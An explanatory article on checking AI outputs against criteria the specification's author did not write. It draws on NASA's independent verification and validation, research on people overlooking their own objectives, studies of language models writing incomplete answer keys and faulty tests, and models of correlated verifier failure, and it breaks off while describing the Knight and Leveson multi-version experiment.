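# Checking AI outputs against criteria their specification's author did not write

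## What it means to check an output by someone else's criteria

Checking an AI output by independent criteria means judging it by standards that come from someone other than the author of its specification. A specification is any statement of what an output must satisfy, such as a prompt, a programmer's ticket, a test suite, a grading rubric, an answer key or a formal mathematical statement. Its author may be a person or a model. Since about the 1970s, aerospace and defence engineers have had a second organisation check critical software. With AI systems, however, the person who writes the prompt often also judges the answer, and coding models commonly write the tests for their own code.

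In every such check, someone writes a specification to express a purpose, and a person or a model produces an output. A verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, then accepts or rejects that output. The acceptable set is all the outputs that would serve the purpose, whether or not the specification allows them. Hardly anyone can write that set out in full, so the specification stands in for it. The verifier may therefore accept an output outside the set (a false acceptance) or reject one inside it (a false rejection).

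Engineers distinguish verification, which compares an output with its specification, from validation, which compares it with the purpose the specification was meant to express. In its standard 1012, the engineering association IEEE (2005) places conformity to requirements under verification, and places under validation whether the software will "solve the right problem" and meet its users' needs. But the standard also keeps an older definition in which validation, like verification, only establishes whether a system satisfies its specified requirements. According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter in a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, practitioners mostly do not separate the two. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a product can pass verification and fail validation when the specification is wrong.

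Either comparison needs an oracle, which is whatever supplies the correct answer that the verifier compares the output against. For a new sorting program, the oracle might be an old sorting program that everyone trusts. More often, it is the expected value that a tester typed beside each input, and a tester with no authoritative source to consult has to guess that value.

### Where error enters

Errors can enter this chain at three places. The output may break the specification. The specification may omit something that matters to the purpose. Or the verifier may enforce an invented requirement, a condition that neither the purpose nor the specification calls for.

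Let *A* be the acceptable set, *S* the set of outputs that meet the specification, and *V* the set of outputs that the verifier passes. An output that breaks the specification lies outside *S*. An omission from the specification leaves some outputs inside *S* but outside *A*, because they meet every written condition but are no use to the person who wanted them. An invented requirement makes the verifier reject some outputs that belong to both *A* and *S*, which leaves them outside *V*.

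Suppose that the verifier takes every criterion from the specification. With unlimited effort, *V* would equal *S*. Real verifiers run a finite number of tests, so *V* starts out larger than *S*. Each useful test shrinks *V* towards *S*, but *V* can never become smaller than *S*. An output that meets the specification but fails the purpose will pass every such test, because it violates none of the conditions the tests are built from. More tests of this kind can find more breaches of the specification, but they cannot reveal what it omits or whether it wrongly excludes outputs that would have served the purpose.

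Criteria from outside the specification can move *V* closer to *A*, but a verifier who is free to add conditions may add ones that nobody needs. The check cannot reveal that one of its own requirements is unnecessary, so someone has to compare the criteria with the output's purpose.

### A function that expands a range

A small programming task illustrates these points. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) uses it to introduce an experiment on tests written by language models. The ticket specifies a function that reads a compact range of integers. Text of the form "a-b" becomes the list of every integer from a to b, inclusive, and a lone "n" becomes a list containing only n.

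Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote careful code for this ticket. The function strips spaces from the ends of the text and splits it at the first hyphen. If there is no hyphen, it converts the whole text to an integer and returns it in a list. Otherwise it converts the text on each side to an integer, raises a clear error if the start exceeds the end, and returns the list of integers between them. The ticket does not require the check for a reversed range.

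A tester who had only the ticket would write tests like the first three below. A second person might add the rest after thinking about what people and programs pass to such a function.

| Input | Reason for the test | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| "3-6" | The ticket's rule for ranges | Returns [3, 4, 5, 6] |
| "4-4" | The ticket includes both ends | Returns [4] |
| "7" | The ticket's rule for a lone integer | Returns [7] |
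| "5-1" | Ends in the wrong order | Stops with a clear error |
| "1-2-3" | One hyphen too many | Crashes while converting "2-3" |
| "" (empty) | Nothing typed | Crashes while converting an empty string |
| "-3-5" | A negative bound | Crashes while converting an empty string |
| "-3" | A lone negative integer | Crashes while converting an empty string |
| "1-" | A range left unfinished | Crashes while converting an empty string |
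| "1-1000000000000" | A slip of the keyboard | Tries to build a list of a trillion integers |

The ticket's own tests all pass, and more tests with other positive numbers would pass too. But the function crashes on "-3-5" because it splits at the first hyphen, which here is the minus sign, and leaves nothing on the left. Python then raises an error about an empty string, even though the user's input wasn't empty. Haeri and Ghelichi count this case, "1-2-3" and the empty string as failures because the caller gets an opaque conversion error instead of a helpful message that the range is malformed. Every model they tried left gaps of this kind.

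Whether these are failures depends on the criterion. Python raises a ValueError when a conversion fails, and the model's code raises the same type of error for a reversed range. A second tester who required only that malformed input produce a ValueError would pass "1-2-3" and the empty string. To count them as failures, a tester has to care about the person who reads the error message, and the ticket doesn't mention that person.

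The right answer for "-3-5" is even harder to settle because it depends on what the function is for. If the function reads page numbers for a print dialogue, a negative bound makes no sense and the function should clearly reject it. If it reads temperatures, it should return the nine integers from −3 to 5. A tester who insisted on the nine integers in the print dialogue would be enforcing an invented requirement, while one who accepted a rejection in the thermometer software would be making a false acceptance. The model had flagged negative numbers as a case it assumed would not occur, so the gap was visible before any test ran, but nothing in the ticket gave anyone a reason to act on the warning.

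The lone "-3" is a borderline case. A reader who takes "n" to mean any integer will say that the code breaks the ticket, while one who pictures only positive numbers will say that the ticket omitted the case. Such differences in interpretation are one reason a second reader is useful even when the specification looks complete.

### From the Space Shuttle to a standing programme

Engineers of critical software call the work of that second reader independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA adopted it as a result of the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Software did not cause the accident, the director of NASA's IV&V programme said on the agency's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2020), but it was a growing part of every mission, and the reviews that followed examined how NASA checked it.

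*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Research Council, 1993) describes an earlier review by a panel of the Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering. In January 1988 the panel reported that IBM both produced the Shuttle's software and did its "independent" verification and validation, with some checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. The panel recommended that bodies outside the Shuttle programme take over responsibility for approving this work. In May 1988 NASA brought in a contractor, Intermetrics, to do the checking.

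By 1992 the Shuttle office wanted to end the arrangement, which then cost $3.2 million a year, because it considered the development process mature. A second committee of the Council, under the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, objected. Since 1988 the outside contractors had written or prompted 37 reports of discrepancies that the developers' own process had missed. Twelve concerned errors that could have led to the loss of the Shuttle or its crew. Four of the most serious errors involved the interaction between the primary flight software, which IBM wrote, and the backup software, which Rockwell wrote, and one of them could have shut down all the main engines. The committee thought each developer had reason to attend mainly to its own components, so errors could go unnoticed wherever no single organisation was responsible.

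The committee later explained that it had not examined the document that defined the interface between the two programs. It was concerned with errors that the developers' tests had missed in how the code implemented those requirements. The developers had therefore left out a set of tests, and a test suite is also a specification. We also can't tell from the count how much of the benefit came from an outside viewpoint and how much came from adding two dozen reviewers, who averaged almost fifteen years of experience in avionics and software. The count does show that dangerous errors had survived a mature process and that people outside that process found them.

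NASA set up its permanent IV&V programme in 1993 and credits the decision to recommendations from the National Research Council and the presidential commission on Challenger. The programme's building in Fairmont, West Virginia, opened that October. Its first mission was the International Space Station, on which documented work began in January 1994, according to NASA's account of the programme's first twenty years.

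The programme's analysts ask questions that go beyond the requirements document. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), their technical procedure, directs them to ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will refrain from what it should not do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. It also tells them to relate whatever they examine to the needs of the organisation that ordered the system. The ticket's own tests for the range function check only whether it does what it should, and not how it responds to adverse conditions, which here are the empty string and "1-2-3".

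### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012 divides independence into three kinds, which apply equally to organisations that evaluate AI systems. The 2004 edition, since superseded, defines them in full. The current edition, IEEE (2024), still covers checking whether products meet their requirements and serve their users, and now applies to whole systems and hardware as well as software. The keywords in its preview, IEEE (2025), include both independent V&V and machine learning.

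In IEEE's account, managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the check. That organisation chooses which parts to examine, how and when. It sends its findings to developers and managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval. Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer cannot withhold funds from an inquiry it finds awkward.

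Technical independence requires verifiers who had no part in the development. They should use their own analysis and testing tools or, where a separate version would be too expensive, test the shared tools for faults that could mask errors in the software. Above all, the verifying team should "formulate its own understanding of the problem" and of how the proposed system solves it. This matters, according to IEEE, because people too close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it.

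This last condition matters most for catching omissions. Managerial and financial independence protect a verifier's freedom to look and to report, but a team with both could still accept the developers' account of what the system is for and check thoroughly against a specification with the same gaps. The National Academies judged what they call internal IV&V, in which a separate team inside the developer's company does the checking, "vulnerable to errors of omission" because both teams share an organisation, an environment and a corporate culture.

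Sources differ on how far verifiers should keep from developers. The National Academies take the strictest position, that the verifying team must in all instances form its understanding of the problem "without influence from the development team". NASA's software assurance standard, reproduced in the agency's *IV&V Surveillance*, is less strict. It has the verifiers work with the developers, read their concept studies and requirements, and build an independent understanding of the project from them. The US Air Force told the 1992 committee that the further a verifying team stood from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could use them. IEEE accordingly recognises an "integrated" form, in which the verifiers sit beside the developers and give up some technical independence for speed.

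A verifier who learns the problem from the developers' documents can repeat the developers' omissions. NASA's instruction to go back to the needs of whoever ordered the system partly remedies this by giving the verifier a source that the developers did not write. Haeri and Ghelichi took a similar precaution on a much smaller scale. Their test-writing models had to work out the expected answers without consulting the code under test, because a tester who sees faulty code tends to mistake the fault for the intended behaviour.

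## Why authors miss what they leave out

An author who rereads a specification can often spot a wrong condition but has much more trouble noticing a missing one, even one they would accept at once if someone else suggested it. Psychologists have measured this in people since the 1970s, and researchers have recently found a similar weakness in language models that write answer keys and tests.

### People listing what they want

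Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can write down what they want from an important decision. In their first study, MBA students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and listed every objective that mattered to the choice. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28 that the researchers had compiled. Finally, they matched their own entries to the ticked ones and ranked the ten most important. The researchers counted a ticked objective as overlooked if the student had written nothing to match it.

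Sixty-two students completed the exercise correctly. On average, they thought of 6.0 of the relevant objectives themselves and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the list. About 71% overlooked at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% overlooked the most important one. These students had all recently chosen a business school, so they knew the subject.

Laziness doesn't explain the omissions well. If some students had stopped early, those who wrote the least should have recognised the most afterwards, but the correlation was slightly positive and not significant. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students did the ranking a week after the listing, so that they would be less likely to remember which objectives had been their own idea. Of these students, 35% had overlooked their most important objective and 79% had overlooked at least one of their top five.

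The third study tested whether repeated attempts would help. Twenty-eight MBA students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives. The researchers told them to come back to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people and sent a reminder halfway through. The students still came up with only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later called important. On a nine-point scale, they rated the objectives they had overlooked at 6.8 on average and the ones they had come up with at 7.4.

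The master list may have given students new objectives rather than reminding them of ones they already had. Ticking a box is easy, and people's criteria can change as they look at examples. As a check, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the list that students rated. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not approving everything they saw. That doesn't prove that they already had every ticked objective in mind. But this makes little difference to a specification's author, because the specification lacks the objective whether a suggestion revives an old wish or creates a new one.

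The researchers' master list had gaps too. Several students in the first study wrote in "school ranking", "alumni support" and the diversity of students and faculty, and the researchers added all three for the second study.

Keeney had seen the same pattern in a company. In 1995 he began interviewing twelve executives of Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. In interviews of about an hour each, he asked about customers, shareholders, society and the executives' own ambitions. He then sent each executive a written list to correct and extend. Together the lists contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. Just one mentioned being a good corporate citizen. This measure is looser than the students' ticks, because it relies on the executives agreeing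 as a group that the merged list described what the company wanted.

None of this establishes that people with incomplete lists make worse decisions, which Bond and colleagues did not test.

### When a list hides its own gaps

A reader who starts from someone else's incomplete list also tends to miss what it lacks. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree (a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes) for a car that would not start. The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each cause accounted for.

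One group saw a tree with six named causes and a seventh branch, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named causes removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" a share of .078 and gave a combined .390 to faults in the starting system, faults in the ignition system and mischief. People who saw the tree without those three causes should therefore have given "all other problems" .468, six times as much. Instead, the share only doubled, and most of the missing .390 went to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that a car was less likely to fail to start.

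Domain knowledge reduced the bias only slightly. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics surely knew that ignition systems fail, but they did not use that knowledge because nothing on the page reminded them of it.

The mechanics were in much the same position as a verifier who has to judge whether a finished specification is complete. Their result supports IEEE's condition that a verifying team form its own understanding of the problem, and suggests that the team should do so before reading the developers' list.

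### Prompts that recover some of what is missing

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for ways to help people identify their objectives. They first asked students who had just seen what they had left out to explain why. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly and fixed on a few aspects of the decision, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

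The researchers then asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship and to go over the list again under one of six instructions. The first lists contained 6.4 objectives on average.

| Instruction for the second attempt | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning that most people list under half, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
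| The same warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| The same warning, with four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

Simply asking students to review their lists produced almost no additions. Warning them that something was almost certainly missing, without hinting at what, produced five times as many. The additions were not trivial, since across the whole study students rated them as highly as their original objectives.

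Category names had mixed results. Adding them to the warning did not reliably improve on the warning alone. In another study, 158 students listed objectives for an MBA programme, and those given category names from the start wrote longer lists than those without. But they later recognised just as many objectives that they had left out, 7.9 on average. Sample objectives did not help, and students who saw four samples overlooked an average of 10.8. The samples were all about reputation, ranking and teaching quality, and may have kept students' attention on those topics. Starting a specification from a few worked examples could narrow its author's attention in the same way.

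Even the better methods missed many objectives. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first thought of, on average, 9.6 of their 21.9 relevant objectives. When they tried again with category names, they thought of 2.9 more. They recognised the remaining nine or so only when they saw them on a master list.

### Models judge better than they list

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, made a similar comparison with language models. They asked each model to judge whether single candidates belonged to a set, and separately to write out the whole set or a test for it. The true set in their definitions is the acceptable set *A*. The authored set *S* is everything that the model's answer key or test suite admits. Two ratios measure how well *S* matches *A*:

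- recall = |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*A*|, the share of acceptable outputs that the specification admits
- precision = |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|, the share of admitted outputs that are acceptable

The F1 score combines the two ratios as 2|*A* ∩ *S*| / (|*A*| + |*S*|). It equals 1 only when the two sets are identical, and it is never more than twice the lower ratio.

The ticket for the range function left out conditions, which made *S* too large. Leaving an answer out of an answer key makes *S* too small, so a good output gets marked wrong. Chen and colleagues mostly study this second kind of omission.

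In one example from Chen and colleagues, the task is to list words that can mean a model or basis for making copies. WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists three: "archetype", "original" and "pilot". Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, returned "archetype" and "original", missed "pilot", and added seven others, including "prototype" and "template". Its recall is 2/3, its precision 2/9 and its F1 score 1/3. But most English speakers would accept "prototype" and "template", so the reference answer is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and base their main comparison on sets whose members can be determined by a mechanical rule.

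That comparison used 240 lists of fifteen English words, each with a simple rule such as "contains a double letter". Each model answered yes or no for every word and, in a separate condition, listed all the words that satisfied the rule. It did both without reasoning first. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.60 when judging and 0.26 when listing. The largest, with 72 billion, scored 0.77 and 0.48. Lists of whole numbers gave a cleaner result, because the models judged single numbers almost perfectly (0.94 to 1.00) but scored only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing the numbers that satisfied the rule.

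The model had every candidate in front of it, so it did not have to remember any. Producing the set was hard because the model had to choose each next word and decide when to stop without having checked the rest. The format explained part of the gap. Asking for "true" or "false" beside every word raised the scores somewhat, but they were still 0.23 to 0.30 below the scores for judging.

The gap closed when the model could use the rule directly. Chen and colleagues asked for a short Python function that tests a word against the rule, then ran it over the list. Even the smallest model scored above 0.99. Reasoning before answering had a similar effect, cutting the gap from 0.26 to 0.01 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to about 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. If a compact rule exists, an author who wants an answer key from a model should therefore ask for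 the rule and use a program to produce the list.

A model writing a test suite for a program seldom has such a rule to work from. It has to infer what the program should return from a description and a few examples. Chen and colleagues collected 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect solutions to 164 programming problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark. The Qwen2.5 models judged single solutions well, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.90. The test suites they wrote rejected at least 94% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

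Most of these suites contained wrong expected results. Of the 164 suites by the 14-billion-parameter model, 115 ran properly but rejected the benchmark's reference solution for this reason. One problem is to write a function that separates groups of parentheses, and its description doesn't cover malformed input. The model's tests required the function to raise an error on such input, which the reference solution does not do.

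Chen and colleagues count this as an invented requirement. As with the range function, though, a program with real users might need such an error.

Reasoning improved test suites less reliably. On 80 of the problems, Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 79% of correct solutions with reasoning, up from 49% without it. For GPT-5.1 the share fell from 39% to 32%, though the overall change in its performance was within the margin of error.

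### A wrong item can be pointed at

If models often write incomplete answer keys, reviewing the keys might catch the gaps. Chen and colleagues tested this by planting errors in 240 answer keys for WordNet meanings. Each reviewer saw every key in three versions: the reference key unchanged, the key with two wrong words added, and the key with two right words removed. Reviewers were asked to name any words to remove and any to add.

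| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Planted omissions recovered | Needless additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught omissions six to seven times less often than wrong words. The largest did better, but mainly by adding words everywhere, including more than five to each key that was already complete. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

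To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the fifteen-word lists with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, letting it see every candidate and the rule. It caught 94% of the planted wrong words and recovered 64% of the omissions. These rates look far more even, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct keys and adding words to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, it beat indiscriminate editing by 30 percentage points on wrong words and 9 on omissions, and the 9-point advantage could be due to chance. The ratio of six or seven therefore applies to small models under one set of conditions, but the stronger model also did better on wrong words than on omissions.

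Wrong items in a key are easier to find than missing ones, and the reason is a logical one that applies to people as much as to models. Suppose a reviewer can ask a perfect judge about any candidate, but only a limited number of times. The reviewer can find every wrong item by asking about each item in the key. But if the key is missing an item that the reviewer hasn't asked about, the judge's answers are the same as if the key were complete. To find the missing item, the reviewer has to think of it first, which the author failed to do.

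A reviewer who knows there should be ten answers and counts nine at least learns that one is missing. The warning in the 2010 experiments gave students similar information, and the master list went further by naming the candidates. By this argument, a reviewer who can't examine every possibility can't guarantee that nothing is missing, though they may well think of the missing item through luck or insight.

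Language models may have additional difficulty noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) tested whether models can detect omitted text. The models did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. They did substantially better when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder. The researchers' explanation is that a model's attention mechanism works by matching against the words in its input, and a gap contains nothing to match.

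Placeholders don't help someone check a specification for gaps, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes this point about models that check AI-written clinical notes. Such a judge can cite the sentence that contains a wrong dose, but it has no sentence to cite when the note leaves out an allergy. In that study, 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses survived a further check, compared with 6.1% of the suspected omissions. When the researchers used a program to search for a better prompt, the best one it found told the judge to enumerate. This turns a search for gaps into a series of checks for things that should be present, though someone still has to supply a good enough list.

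Review can even skew an answer key's errors further toward omissions. If reviewers only delete, each correct deletion raises precision, but recall cannot rise because nothing is added. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that had produced 43,227 school test questions, with a model reviewing its own answer keys over several rounds. An automated evaluator flagged 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions in those keys. Wrong inclusions became rarer from round to round, while omissions became more common. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because when the evaluator rechecked questions of this type that it had failed, it failed only a quarter of them again.

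Gaps in a key also carry over into any model that trains on it. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to name a number that satisfied a rule, rewarding it whenever its answer appeared in the key. The model reached 97.2% accuracy with an exact key and 95.3% with a key written by another model, but that second key was unusually good, with a recall of 0.93. On word meanings, where recall was only 0.51, accuracy fell by 18.5 points, though that figure is inflated because WordNet supplied both the better key and the final marking.

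### Self-tests that repeat the misreading

A model that writes a checking program can test it before handing it over. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when models do this. The researchers gave 19 models 222 tasks, including bank and shop transactions and repairs to real software. For each task, a model had to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one, but it did not have to solve the task itself. The researchers then ran each program on hidden examples (4,993 in all), including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

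All 19 models were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. The top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of the valid ones. The rejection rates overstate how well the models could identify bad solutions, because many of the programs rejected everything. In the records from nine models that the researchers analysed in detail, such programs accounted for about nine in ten false rejections.

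In one task, the solution had to call a software function with an optional argument. According to the documentation, the argument takes a default value when a call omits it. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a checking program that treated the missing argument as empty, so it rejected valid calls that relied on the default. The model had tested its program on valid examples, but all of them supplied the argument, so the tests passed without revealing the error.

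GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it wrote a program to check repairs to a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. The program forbade changes to certain source files, although a valid repair could edit one of them. In the model's own tests, the repair was always in a different file, *query.py*. The model fixed several technical problems until the tests came out as intended, but the unnecessary restriction stayed in place. Testing more valid repairs to *query.py* would not have exposed it. Testing more invalid repairs would not have helped either, because the program could reject a bad repair for breaking this restriction and appear to work correctly.

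Yin and colleagues traced sixteen such programs. Half had passed tests that used only solutions the faulty condition allowed. For the other half, the model never got the program to accept a complete valid solution, often because it had used up its budget for running code, but submitted the program anyway. One of these programs identified office products by a list of keywords that lacked "headphones", so it found only two office items in an order that contained three and rejected all nine valid solutions. The researchers chose the sixteen to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't indicate how common either problem is.

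Published benchmarks contain similar errors. Before testing any model, Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official checking programs or answer keys were faulty. Five of those keys conflicted with the rules on default arguments, which Qwen3.7 Plus also got wrong. Another 35 tasks came from a benchmark whose software counted skipped tests as passes.

Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a checking program back to the task, then testing it with a solution that differs in a way the task permits. They have not measured how well this works. The method should expose conditions that the author added without thinking, because they are visible in the code and can be questioned. Choosing what to vary still takes some imagination, and a second model may repeat the first one's misreading.

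### What a known-correct solution can repair

Chen and colleagues expected a model could fix its own lists, because the models were better at judging items than at listing them. They had each model write ten varied lists, pooled the entries, and asked the same model to judge them one by one. The result was no better overall than a single list. The ten lists together contained at most 55% of the acceptable items, and each model judged its own borderline suggestions much less reliably than the researchers' examples.

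Information from outside the author worked much better. Chen and colleagues ran each model-written test suite on one known-correct solution and discarded the suite if it rejected that solution. Before this filtering, the suites rejected between 58% and 95% of the correct solutions, depending on which model wrote the suites. The suites that passed rejected about 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites passed. For the weakest author, Mistral-7B, a quarter of the suites that passed were useless because they accepted everything.

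Most of the discarded suites could be repaired. A typical one had sensible inputs but wrong expected results, so Chen and colleagues ran the known-correct solution on those inputs and replaced the wrong results with its output. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%. Across four models, the share rose by a factor of 3.3 to 10.6, with the largest gain for the weakest author. The repaired suites still caught at least 94% of incorrect solutions, which suggests that the models chose inputs well and failed mainly at working out the expected results.

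The repaired suites rejected correct code somewhat more often when it was unfamiliar. Most of the correct solutions in the main test came from Qwen models. When Chen and colleagues used solutions from other model families, false rejections rose to between 8% and 16% for the three authors they report. The repair also could not remove invented requirements, such as the error for malformed parentheses, because these had no expected value to replace.

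Both methods need a correct solution to start from, and on a real project that may be what the model is supposed to produce. Any mistake in that solution also carries over into the repaired tests. If a supposedly correct version of the range function ignored the minus sign and turned "-3-5" into [3, 4, 5], the repaired tests would treat [3, 4, 5] as the right answer.

The probe catches only tests that reject too much. The ticket's tests for the range function would pass the probe and still miss the crash on "-3-5".

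## Why two checks can miss the same error

Verifiers often show correlated failure, which means that they miss the same errors more often than they would by chance. This makes a second verifier less useful than its own error rate suggests. Two verifiers fail independently if one missing an error doesn't change the probability that the other misses it too. In that case, if each overlooks an error in 2% of outputs, both will do so in 2% of 2%, or one output in 2,500. Correlated failure makes the true rate higher.

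### When some errors are harder to find

Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program to one specification and taking a vote among their outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how often several versions would fail on the same input, and showed that such shared failures happen even when the people writing the versions work in complete isolation. The same reasoning applies to verifiers.

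Let *t*(*x*) be the chance that a verifier picked at random misses an error in output *x*. If the output has no error, or has one that everybody notices, *t*(*x*) is 0. Now pick two verifiers separately. On one particular output, the chance that both miss the error is *t*(*x*) × *t*(*x*), or *t*(*x*)². The chance that both miss an error in an output drawn at random is the average of this over all outputs, E[*t*²]. Since the variance of *t* is E[*t*²] − (E[*t*])² by definition,

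E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*)

The first term on the right is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both checks would miss an error if their misses were independent. The second term measures how much difficulty varies between outputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all outputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that *t* is 0.4 on 5% of outputs and 0 on the rest. Each verifier misses an error on 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 of outputs. Both miss an error on 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008 of outputs, which is twenty times the 0.02² = 0.0004 we would expect if their misses were independent. The rate is higher because the first verifier misses errors only on the difficult 5% of outputs, where the second has a 40% chance of missing them too, compared with 2% across all outputs.

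The table compares this example with two other cases. In one, verifiers miss the error independently of each other. In the other, every verifier misses the error in 1% of outputs, and each has a 25% chance of missing it in another 4%. A single verifier has the same miss rate in all three cases.

| Number of verifiers | All miss, if independent | All miss, *t* = 0.4 on 5% | All miss, *t* = 1 on 1% and 0.25 on 4% |
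|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.0032 | 0.0106 |
| 5 | 0.000000003 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |

The last column shows the effect of an omission from the specification. If every verifier takes all its criteria from a ticket that doesn't mention negative numbers, *t* is 1 for outputs that fail only on negative numbers. Extra verifiers soon catch the errors that some of them can detect, but the joint miss rate never falls below 1%.

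These figures are averages over all the verifiers that someone might have picked, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. Nobody can calculate the variance for a new project either, because that would take many verifiers working on the same outputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, therefore conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between two versions and cannot assume it away. (Variation in difficulty also makes estimates of undetected errors come out too low when they rest on the overlap between two reviewers' findings.)

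The formula also leaves out the good outputs that a second verifier may wrongly reject. If an output must satisfy both verifiers, either one can reject it because of an invented requirement. Two verifiers that each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs will together reject between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

### Checks that work in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee drew both versions from the same population, so whatever was hard for one was hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller removed that assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If method A misses errors with probability *t*A(*x*) and method B with probability *t*B(*x*), the chance that both miss is

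E[*t*A*t*B] = E[*t*A] × E[*t*B] + Cov(*t*A, *t*B)

The covariance is positive if the same outputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if outputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case both methods miss the same error less often than they would if they were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose that A and B each miss 40% of errors on their own difficult 5% of outputs. If those are the same outputs, both miss an error in 0.008 of cases. This falls to 0.004 if half of them are the same, and to zero if none are. The rate is lower than the 0.0004 expected from independent checks only if the methods share less than one in twenty of their difficult outputs. Using partly different methods therefore helps a good deal, but few pairs are likely to be different enough to justify multiplying their miss rates.

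Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance between two versions of a program, but they were more hopeful about two ways of looking for faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the formula to an experiment in which computer science students checked two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted faults, all of which either method could find. The results came from 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran functional tests.

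| Checks applied | Faults left in program 1 | Faults left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reading | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One round of testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In program 2 the two methods complemented each other. For one fault, 94% of the testers missed it but only 15% of the readers did. For another, 81% of the readers missed it but only 28% of the testers did. One check of each kind would therefore leave fewer faults than if the two methods missed faults independently. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, yet a mixed pair would still leave fewer faults than two checks of the same kind. The researchers did not pair students up, but calculated the figures for two checks from the share of students who missed each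 fault.

If B is much weaker than A, applying A twice can leave fewer errors than applying each method once, even if the two tend to miss different errors. Either method could have found every planted fault, so the experiment didn't test faults that neither can reveal.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, an experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the result that most versions produce. Engineers had already used this approach in the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

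*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities about 3,000 miles apart each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and gave each of them fifteen sample inputs with the expected results. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

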